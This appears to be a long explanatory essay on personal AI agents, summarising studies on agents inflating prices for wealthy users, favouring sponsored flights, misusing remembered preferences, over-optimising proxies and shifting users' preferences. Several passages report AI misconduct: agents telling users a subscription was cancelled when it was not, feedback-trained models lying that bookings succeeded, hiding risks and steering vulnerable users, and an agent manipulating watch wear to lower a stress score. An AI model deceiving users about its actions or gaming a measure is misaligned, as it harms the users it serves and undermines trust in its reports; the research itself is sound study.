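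The agents also rarely mentioned that they had weighed the price against anything else. If Dana's agent said "I chose the faster train because you can afford it", she could correct it at once. If it just presented a ticket for 55, she might assume it was the cheapest.

The study has other limits. Each trial was a single request with a neutral system prompt, so the study doesn't show what happens in a longer conversation or when a developer tells the agent not to profile its users. The invented users were either clearly rich or clearly struggling, which may have exaggerated the effect, since real people's finances vary more gradually. The researchers left out five of the 39 combinations of model and domain because the models often invented options or prices in those cases.

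The study did not test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The clearest override came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the older models in the study. Newer models may follow a request for the cheapest flight more closely, as Opus 4.8 did, but still recommend much more expensive options when the user doesn't mention price.

### Hiding data and setting a price limit

One possible remedy is to hide some of the user's data. The researchers blocked each characteristic in turn while the agent could still look up the other four. The gaps for flights were:

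| What the agent could not see | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | $107 | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| Finances | −$11 | −$1 | $4 | $17 |
| Job | $117 | $123 | $224 | $197 |
| Health | $92 | $88 | $176 | $155 |
| Life events | $113 | $96 | $214 | $178 |
| Neighbourhood | $119 | $99 | $214 | $178 |

Hiding the user's finances nearly closed the gap, while hiding anything else left most of it or widened it. When the researchers hid the user's job, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew by 40 per cent, from $122 to $171 a month. They suggest that the agent relied more on the financial information that remained.

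The study's design almost guaranteed that hiding finances would work, so that result is less reassuring than it looks. Wealthy and poorer users had the same mix of jobs and neighbourhoods. Once the agent couldn't see their finances, it had no way to tell the two groups apart. It might still have recommended more expensive flights to executives than to hourly workers, but comparing wealthy and poorer users wouldn't have revealed this.

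Personal details are often correlated in real life. If Dana disconnected her bank account, her agent could still estimate her wealth from her job title, her address or a message about her pension. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that withholding data is not enough, and that an agent also has to limit what it infers and how it uses those inferences.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, raise the same concern about health and immigration status, which an agent could infer from data it collected for other tasks. They propose a duty of loyalty, which would require companies behind consumer agents to act in users' best interests and without undisclosed conflicts of interest. A rule about conflicts alone wouldn't cover the agents in the flight study, because nobody had paid them to favour expensive tickets.

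A numerical price limit worked better than the word "cheapest". When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent can interpret "cheapest" loosely, but a $250 flight clearly breaks a $200 limit. The limit also caps the gap at $109 for any agent that respects it, because the cheapest flight on the list cost $91.

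A spending limit doesn't guarantee the cheapest fare, though. If Dana set a limit of 60, her agent could book a ticket for 55 even though she wanted the one for 30. To choose a tighter limit, she would need to know roughly what the tickets cost, which is one of the things she wanted the agent to find out.

### When the seller also has a say

In the flight study, the agents had no instruction to favour any option. Booking sites often earn more from some tickets than others, and may tell their agents this. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on such a site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model then chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one that cost about half as much.

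Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64.1 per cent of users whose messages suggested high social and economic status, and to 48.6 per cent of those whose messages suggested low status. The user's apparent wealth influenced the advice here too, although the seller's prompt makes it harder to consider any of these recommendations good service.

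To analyse the models' choices, Wu and colleagues used a formula in which a user's benefit from a ticket is

value of the ticket − price / user's wealth

Under this formula, an extra $700 matters 40 times as much to someone with $5,000 as to someone with $200,000. The formula sensibly treats the same sum as a bigger sacrifice for a poorer person. But it assumes that two people with the same wealth mind the price equally, so it would treat Dana like anyone else with her balance.

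In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with 12 models, most of them newer open-weight ones. In one test, they told GPT-3.5 Turbo how much money the user had and what commission the site would earn. With a 1 per cent commission, it recommended the sponsored flight 15 per cent of the time to a user with $500 and 93 per cent of the time to a user with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the rate by no more than 7 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but the result shows how strongly a single fact about the user can affect a recommendation.

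The team also tested what users could do about it, by adding a short instruction to the request:

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

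The percentages show how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight. Asking for a different attitude helped much less than giving a rule for choosing. However, these models had only two flights to compare, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200 when it failed to follow a request for the cheapest. The table would also let Dana see the cheaper fare herself if the agent recommended the wrong flight.

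### Remembered preferences that do not apply

An accurate profile can also mislead an agent. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that applies the remembered preference will recommend the wrong music.

Feng and colleagues gave models and people a request and a remembered preference, and asked whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it or be ignored. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was correct 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 28 per cent and GPT-5 12 per cent, although the models' prompt included an instruction to judge whether the preference applied. When there were several irrelevant preferences at once, GPT-5 never judged all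 of them correctly, while people did so 75 per cent of the time.

Part of the cause may be how agents retrieve memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems tend to return loosely related memories when they should return none. The language models then gave more attention to these memories than to the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length. This fits the pattern that Feng and colleagues found, though attention inside a model doesn't prove that the memories caused its mistakes.

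Their remedy resembles the calculation about Dana's fare. The assistant considers what the user might want, then estimates how likely someone with those preferences would be to phrase the request that way. Someone who wanted loud music at bedtime would probably not ask for help sleeping. This method improved the models' accuracy in judging what users wanted by about 35 per cent.

### Old habits and changes of mind

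A profile can also go out of date, or the user can change their mind while the agent is working. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested both with 192 booking situations in 16 areas, including flights, restaurants and doctor's appointments. Liu ran each situation in an ordinary version and nine variants that each changed one thing. A program played the user and answered the agent's questions.

The agent received a request, a dated list of the user's past preferences, and standing instructions, such as "take the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements". To succeed, it had to book the right option with the right extras, stay within its budget and authority, protect personal details and report truthfully what it had done. The success rates of seventeen open-weight models ranged from 2 to 82 per cent of the test scenarios. A simple program with hand-written rules succeeded in every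 scenario, so the agents had all the information they needed.

To test whether old preferences affect agents' choices, Liu added an earlier preference that conflicted with the user's current requirement. For instance, the user might once have said that any cheap flight would do, and later that they needed a nonstop one. The share of choices that broke the current requirement rose only from 19 to 21 per cent, which could be chance.

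That seems to contradict Feng and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. Liu's agents had to choose between two dated statements on the same subject, and could follow the newer one. In the music example, the memory is still true and no later statement cancels it, so the assistant has to work out that the memory doesn't apply. A large bank balance is more like the music preference, because it doesn't contradict Dana's request and nothing in her records marks it as irrelevant.

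Liu's agents made many mistakes even without a conflict. In the ordinary version, 14 per cent of runs ended with the cheapest option even though it didn't meet the user's requirement, and 9 per cent ended with an unrequested upgrade. Agents could also give a habit too little weight. The user always bought a particular extra in some situations, but the agents left it out of 40 per cent of the bookings where the user wanted it. They may have been following a separate standing instruction not to buy extras unless asked.

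In another version, the list recorded that the user hadn't decided about a requirement and had explicitly told the agent to ask before booking. The agents asked only 46 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed.

In a test of how agents handle a change of mind, the user added a second requirement after the agent's first action. The agents booked the new correct option in 54 per cent of runs, and their overall success rate was 10 points higher than in the ordinary version. Liu attributes the higher rate to an easier choice, because only one of the six options met both requirements. When the user instead only repeated the original requirement, success rose by just 2 points. The test therefore shows that agents can take in a new requirement, but not that they are good at revising a plan.

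Liu tested only open-weight models, with their extended reasoning turned off or set low, so stronger agents may do better. The users also stated their rules much more clearly than most people do. Dana's agent, for example, may have to work out from one remark at breakfast that she no longer minds paying for a faster train.

In separate tests, the user asked the agent to cancel a subscription, and the website offered a discount or a one-month pause instead. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that rule, agents accepted one in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three models accounted for nearly all of these. Across both sets of attempts, 440 ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of those the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled.

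## What goes wrong when the agent maximises an imperfect estimate?

Suppose Dana's agent has a fairly good estimate of what she likes. It scores every restaurant that delivers to her address and orders from the one with the highest score. The estimate may be accurate for most restaurants but wrong about that one, because a high score can come from an error in the estimate as well as from good food. These errors matter more as the agent searches more options or gains more freedom to rearrange her life to raise the score.

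A score used in this way is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the agent optimises instead of what Dana cares about. Goodhart's law, a saying about economic policy, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This happens often but not always, and it can have several causes.

### The best-looking option is probably overrated

Suppose ten restaurants would please Dana equally, and the agent's estimate for each is right on average but off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the restaurant with the highest estimate, which is probably one whose error is large and positive. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of ten such estimates are 3.078 apart on average, so the highest is about 1.5 above the true value. With 100 restaurants, it is about 2.5 above.

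*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option should disappoint on average even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, choosing among three equally good options leads to an average disappointment of 0.85.

If the restaurants are equally good, Dana only gets a worse dinner than the agent predicted. She loses more if the agent gives up something reliable for the overrated option. Suppose her usual curry is worth 1 more to her than a meal from any new restaurant, and the agent knows exactly how much she likes the curry but has noisy estimates for the rest. With three new restaurants, the agent wrongly drops the curry 40 per cent of the time. With ten it does so 82 per cent of the time, and with 100 almost always. A longer list gives the agent more chances to greatly overestimate a restaurant,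 even if its estimates are no less accurate for the restaurants added.

### What the estimate leaves out

An estimate without noise can still fail if it leaves out something the user cares about. The fare formula, for example, ranked a fifteen-hour journey highest because it left out how Dana would feel afterwards.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when an omission like this is certain to do serious harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot maximises a utility function that includes only some of them. All the attributes depend on the same limited resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

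The first proof shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its score will be at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the robot could still reduce it a little to gain more of something that counts towards its score.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest level of some attributes may be tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions. One is that pushing any attribute far enough eventually takes away more value than it adds, for example because of diminishing returns. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do real damage. Under these conditions, the person ends up worse off than at the start. The loss can be as large as you like if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds however the robot searches and whichever attributes the utility function includes, as long as the function omits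 at least one.

Suppose Dana has ten free hours a week to divide between rest and friends, and the value of her week is

ln(hours of rest) + ln(hours with friends)

The logarithms give diminishing returns, so going from one hour to two adds as much as going from four to eight. Her agent counts only the rest.

| Hours of rest (the agent's score) | Hours with friends | Value to Dana |
|---|---|---|
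| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The first three extra hours of rest make her week better, and the next three cancel the gain. After that she is worse off than when the agent started, and the value of her week falls without limit as her time with friends approaches zero. The agent's score rises throughout. If the agent checked with her only in the early weeks, it would find good evidence that more rest makes her happier.

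Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example about a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimises only two of these. Whichever two it optimises, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

The theorem describes optimisation taken to its limit, and an agent that books one dinner is far from that limit. The theorem also depends on trade-offs, and Dana gives up nothing if the agent finds her the same train for less money. An agent that arranged her evenings for months to improve a single number would be much closer to the model.

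### Lowering a stress score

Suppose Dana wants less stressful weeks, and her agent uses the weekly stress score from her watch as a proxy. The agent first checks whether the score has matched how good her weeks were. Each tense meeting adds 30 points of stress and makes her week worse by 3. Choir adds 20 points but makes her week better by 5.

| Tense meetings that week | Stress score | Value of the week to Dana |
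|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 80 | −1 |
| 3 | 110 | −4 |

Whenever the score is 10 points lower, her week is better by exactly 1, so the agent predicts that cutting the score by 20 points will improve her week by 2.

The agent can't move a tense meeting, because Dana's colleagues have to attend it too, but it can take choir out of her calendar. It replaces choir with a quiet evening, which is worth 1 to her and adds no stress. This change improves the score by 20 but leaves her worse off by 4.

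The agent's records were accurate. But choir added the same 20 points every week, so it did not affect the comparison between weeks. The correlation came entirely from the meetings, yet the agent changed something other than the meetings. More weeks like these would only have made it more confident. A week when choir was cancelled could have revealed the problem, if the agent had asked Dana how that week went. Because a stress score mostly tracks arousal, the same mistake could affect anything she finds exciting.

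### Changing when Dana wears the watch

The agent could also lower the score without changing Dana's week. If it reminds her to charge her watch at seven on Thursdays, the watch won't record choir and the score will again fall by 20. The agent might do this without intending to hide anything, by trying reminders at different times and keeping the one followed by the lowest scores.

For step counts, the effect is the opposite. A tracker on a bedside table counts no steps, so a message that gets someone to put it on can look as if it got them to walk. An agent that optimises either measure therefore needs to know when the user was wearing the device. Even then, missing readings are hard to interpret, because people may take a device off for reasons related to what it measures.

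### Trials of adaptive health prompts

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a system that optimised step counts. In 2024, Google researchers enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States for 60 days. One group received no prompts from the study. People in the other three groups received one message a day, on one of six themes, in the morning or the afternoon.

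For one of these groups, the researchers chose the theme and time at random. For another, they used fixed rules based on the barriers to exercise and preferred times that people had reported at the start. For the last, an algorithm learned which messages to send. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after a message, relative to their usual level. The team analysed 7,711 people who had enough data and met the other criteria.

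| How the study chose messages | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 | Would recommend the messages | Rated their customisation and relevance favourably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78 | 63 | 74.0% | 26.7% |
| By fixed rules | 58 | 75 | 70.6% | 24.5% |
| By the learning algorithm | 296 | 210 | 77.6% | 37.0% |

The extra steps are relative to the group without prompts. In the first month, the algorithm clearly did better than both other methods. In the second month, the main test, it still did better than no prompts, but its lead over the other methods could have been due to chance.

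Here the proxy and people's own opinions moved in the same direction. The algorithm's users walked more and were more likely to find the messages relevant. They were also more willing to recommend the messages than people in the fixed-rules group, although their smaller lead over the random group could be due to chance. The algorithm came to favour messages about people's ability to exercise, which received the best ratings.

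This evidence is encouraging but limited. Participants answered survey questions about the messages, but not about whether they felt better or were glad to have walked more. Only 39 per cent completed the survey, and some people in the group without prompts also rated the prompts well. Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect faded partly because the algorithm was rewarded only for people's immediate response, not for keeping them interested over the long term.

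The trial also shows why a comparison group matters. People whose messages the algorithm chose walked about 676 more steps a day in the first month than before the study, but people who got no prompts also walked about 390 more. An agent that compared Dana only with her past self would attribute the whole increase to its messages. The researchers didn't directly measure how long people wore their trackers, so some of the extra steps could have come from longer wear.

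*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) reports two Austrian trials that tested whether a heart sensor could be used to choose good moments for a one-minute exercise. Sixty people did slow breathing, and 50 either focused on their breath or looked at a nearby object. The system prompted them when their heart rate variability had been unusually low for their level of movement, and at random times.

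Heart rate variability rose more when the sensor timed the exercise than when the timing was random. In the ten minutes after an exercise, the extra rise was about 13 per cent in the first trial and 9 per cent in the second. It was also larger than the natural recovery after similar dips without an exercise. But people's reported stress fell by the same small amount with either timing, about 0.12 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and 0.07 in the second.

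Better timing therefore improved the proxy but had no detectable extra benefit for how people felt. An agent like Affective Agent, which judges its actions by the body's response, would probably still choose the sensor's timing. Slow breathing also directly changes the gaps between heartbeats, so it can improve the reading even if the person feels no calmer. The rise in variability may be good for the heart, but the trials were too short to show this. They may also have missed a small difference in reported stress, because participants weren't very stressed at the start and only 20 people in the first trial received any sensor-timed prompts.

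Another Austrian study, *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* (Kunas, Jung and colleagues, 2026), gave 46 employees a wristband and a stress app for six weeks. The app offered short exercises when heart measurements or reported mood crossed a threshold, and it learned from users' ratings which exercises to offer. Two self-reported measures of stress fell, but the ratio of slow to fast variations in heart rhythm rose from 1.52 to 1.80, a change researchers have traditionally read as more stress. The other measures of stress did not change significantly.

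An agent judging the app by that ratio would have stopped offering it, while one judging by the two self-reports might have offered it more. Neither would have had good grounds, because the study had no group without the app, participants received only about ten exercises each on average, and roughly half of the possible sensor data was missing. Researchers also dispute whether the ratio measures stress at all.

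*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid some of these problems. In a nine-month trial planned to start in autumn 2026, an algorithm will decide twice a day, except on Sundays, whether to send each of 75 people an activity suggestion. The algorithm is meant to improve how people feel about being active, which they will report in a weekly questionnaire. Liu and colleagues chose this goal because people who enjoy activity are more likely to keep it up.

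The design also allows for the possibility that suggestions become a nuisance. The algorithm treats falling use of the app, skipped surveys and less time wearing the Fitbit as signs that someone finds the suggestions less useful, and it can account for how this might affect their feelings about exercise weeks later.

Even this system sometimes relies on a proxy. When someone skips the full questionnaire, the algorithm estimates the answer from other data, including their steps, how they expect to feel about activity, and a shorter questionnaire if one is available. Liu and colleagues have so far compared versions of the algorithm only in a simulator based on an earlier trial.

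### When modest optimisation helps

Most useful software optimises a proxy, and having a decent proxy often leads to better choices than having none. If Dana's agent picked whichever of five ordinary restaurants looked best to it, she would probably eat better than if it picked one at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, help to explain when this works. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error. If both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and the agent looks only at options that score above a high level m, the average true value of those options is about

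m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them, which is negative if the proxy tends to underrate better options.

Suppose the restaurants' true values have a standard deviation of 2, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. Then a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, so 80 per cent of the apparent advantage is real. The best-looking of 100 restaurants would seem about 5.6 better than average but would actually be about 4.5 better. The agent would overrate it by 1.1, compared with 2.5 if all the restaurants were equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, likewise report that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

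Now suppose the agent chooses Dana's evenings by how little stress they cause, but her best evenings are often exciting. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so each point gained on the proxy makes her evening a quarter of a point worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out cases like this by assuming that true values vary more than errors do. An agent can't make that assumption about a stress score until it has checked the score against what Dana says about her evenings.

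Rare but very large errors are another danger. Suppose one restaurant listing in a thousand contains a mistake that makes it look far better than all the others. An agent will choose such a listing if it finds one, and the chance of finding one rises from 1 per cent when it considers ten listings to 99 per cent when it considers 5,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the likelihood of extreme errors determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern, optimisation stays useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common.

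Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a proxy with omissions can help under certain conditions. The proxy must include the attributes that currently matter most to the person, relative to how much of other things must be given up for them. The agent must not waste resources, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to increase an included one. The agent must also make only small changes before the person reviews the proxy. Dana's free time meets these conditions at first, when she has two hours of rest and eight with friends, because another hour of rest is worth more to her than an hour with friends. Once she has five hours of each, another hour of either is worth the same to her, and an agent that keeps adding rest starts to make her worse off.

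The step-count trial also involved modest optimisation, because the algorithm could choose among only twelve combinations of theme and time, and people could ignore its messages. An agent with access to Dana's calendar could pursue the same goal by cancelling a dinner with friends to make time for a walk.

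## Can the agent change what the user wants?

An agent that arranges Dana's evenings for months may change what she wants as well as misjudge it. Suppose she values an evening at choir at 5 and an evening of television at 2. Her agent takes her high stress scores on Thursdays as a sign that she would rather be at home, and starts suggesting evenings in. Some months later, she values television at 8 and choir at 1. The agent has done well by her later preferences, because she now spends her Thursdays on something she values at 8, but by her earlier preferences each of those evenings is worth 3 less than an evening at choir.

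### How a guess can confirm itself

The agent's suggestions affect the evidence it learns from. Suppose it starts with no idea whether Dana prefers choir or television. At six o'clock on ten Thursdays, when she is tired, it suggests staying in, and she accepts six times. If it uses the Boltzmann formula with β at 1 and a difference of 1 between the options, it ends with a probability of 0.88 that she prefers television.

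If the agent had said nothing, Dana might have gone to choir eight times out of ten, and the same formula would have put the probability that she prefers television below 0.01. The agent wrongly treats evenings it suggested as ones she chose unprompted. If it had known that people accept 75 per cent of such suggestions when they prefer television and 60 per cent when they prefer choir, it would have calculated a probability of 0.37 from the same ten evenings. But an agent that makes the suggestion every week has no unprompted Thursdays for comparison.

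As the agent grows more confident, it suggests more evenings in, and Dana has fewer chances to show that it is wrong. A user profile can have the same effect, because a note such as "prefers quiet evenings" influences how the agent interprets her next message. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) proposes that a system's later inferences may rely more on its earlier reasoning and less on what the user has just said, but leaves testing this to future work.

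Dana's calendar would show the same empty Thursdays in three different situations. The agent may have narrowed her options by no longer mentioning rehearsals, in which case she would go if it reminded her. She may have formed a habit of sitting down on the sofa without thinking about choir, although she would still say she likes choir better. Or her preferences may have changed, so that she would pick television even if she were rested and reminded about choir. To find out, the agent could stop suggesting evenings in, bring back the reminders for a few weeks and ask her which she would rather do.

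### How much preferences move

Some of the change in what a user wants would happen without the agent. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. People also rate the same thing differently from one day to the next, so part of this movement may be noise.

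Agents can be slow to notice such changes. Li and colleagues wrote six-month conversation histories for simulated users, in which the user mentioned a life event but not the preference it had changed. They then asked 25 models to pick the response that suited the user now. When the models got a changed preference wrong, they all chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model answered 52.8 per cent of all the five-option questions correctly. The questions were unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. An agent with this weakness could keep suggesting things that suited Dana last spring, and so prolong tastes she would otherwise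 have lost.

There is also evidence that using AI shifts preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute chat, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared both in people who had initially preferred an AI and in those who had preferred a human.

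In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those given personal topics to discuss each day, but changed little among those given non-personal topics, from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is good evidence that the personal conversations caused the shift.

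The shift is not necessarily bad. After the short chats, people rated the AI as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, so some may have corrected a mistaken belief about it. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would choose, and do not know whom they turned to afterwards.

### Preferences as part of the state

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function is fixed, and the agent's actions change only the world. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the person's preferences into the state as well. The state then has two parts. One is s, the situation outside the person, and the other is θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both, with probability

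T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. For Dana, s includes the day of the week and θ includes how much she values choir and television.

Standard training tries to maximise a sum of rewards over time, without specifying which θ supplies each one. If Dana rates every evening as it happens, the sum is

R_θ₀(evening 0) + R_θ₁(evening 1) + R_θ₂(evening 2) + ...

The algorithm favours whatever raises the total, and one way to raise it is to make Dana easier to please. It can do this without a plan to manipulate her, just by trying different suggestions and keeping the ones that lead to high scores. A developer who assumes that θ never changes will miss this problem.

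Carroll and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so the first one he sees scores −100. Seeing it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. Over two steps the algorithm gains nothing by converting him, but over three or more it does best by converting him at once. They also prove a more general result for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, where the change can't be reversed. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an algorithm that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing the person.

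Dana's Thursdays fit this pattern. Suppose her preferences change all at once after 20 evenings of television. For those 20 weeks the agent scores 2 an evening, when it could have scored 5 by encouraging choir, so it falls 60 points behind. After that it scores 8 an evening and gains 3 points a week, so it catches up 20 weeks later, at week 40, and is ahead from then on.

This comparison assumes that the later Dana's 8 and the earlier Dana's 5 are on the same scale. Any system that adds up a user's ratings over several months relies on the same assumption, though there may be no fact that makes it true.

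### Whose scores should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use. Here are Dana's totals over two years, or 104 Thursdays, under three of them:

| Preferences that score each evening | Choir every week | Television every week |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has that evening (real-time reward) | 520 | 712 |
| Those she has at the end (final reward) | 520 | 832 |
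| Those she had at the start (initial reward) | 520 | 208 |

Real-time reward, which scores an agent by the user's preferences at each moment, gives the agent an incentive to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to using this kind of reward, because each click reflects what the user prefers at the time.

Final reward favours television even more strongly, because it leaves out what she thought along the way. Over half a year, or 26 Thursdays, real-time reward would still favour choir, by 130 to 88, but final reward would already favour television, by 208 to 130. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

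Initial reward protects Dana's choir evenings, even if she has good reason to give them up. If she took up pottery and lost interest in singing, the agent would keep steering her back to the choir. Initial reward can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An agent that scores outcomes by his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

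The agent could instead use the preferences Dana would have had without it. It would then have to guess how her life would have gone, and it would still push the poet into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. A stricter version forbids the agent to influence how her preferences develop at all. That rules out the television campaign, but also any help that might lead her to enjoy cooking more.

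Another option is to let the agent consider only the next step. If it compared 5 with 2, it would suggest choir. But if its score depended on whether Dana accepted a suggestion at six o'clock, when she is tired, it might suggest television every week and change her preferences without looking ahead. Clickbait, an example from Carroll and colleagues, gets attention now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

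Developers could also treat one set of preferences as the correct one, such as what Dana would want after careful thought, but then somebody has to decide which set.

The most cautious of the eight allows an action only if Dana would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences she could come to have. The television campaign fails because she would rate it lower under her earlier preferences. Suggesting an extra concert with her choir would also fail, even though she would love the concert, because if she came to prefer television, she would rather have stayed at home. The rule counts those preferences even though she may never develop them. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

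We can't settle mathematically which notion is right. Suppose Dana had started out valuing television at 5 and choir at 2, and after months of encouragement valued choir at 8 and television at 1. The numbers would be the same as in the earlier example, yet many people would say the agent had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same structure as Bob's can make the influence look desirable.

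### Training on users' approval

Experiments show how quickly a language model can learn a user's weak points through training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users would. They then trained the model to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

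In one setting that closely resembles a personal agent's work, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through, to continue as if there had been no error, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues accept that this setup is unrealistic, but it comes closest of the four settings to changing what somebody wants.

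The model could also treat users differently. In a setting where users discussed their problems, the researchers made only 2 per cent of them likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with a description of the user, similar to the profile a personal agent keeps.

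Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm in that setting, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

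The users were simulated, and the conversations had only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly to the small one. The researchers describe most of what they found as exploiting flaws in the feedback rather than lastingly changing the user's preferences.

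Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behaviour along with other changes. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

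Users can also approve of harmful conversations in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for any that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect a real wish to let somebody else decide.

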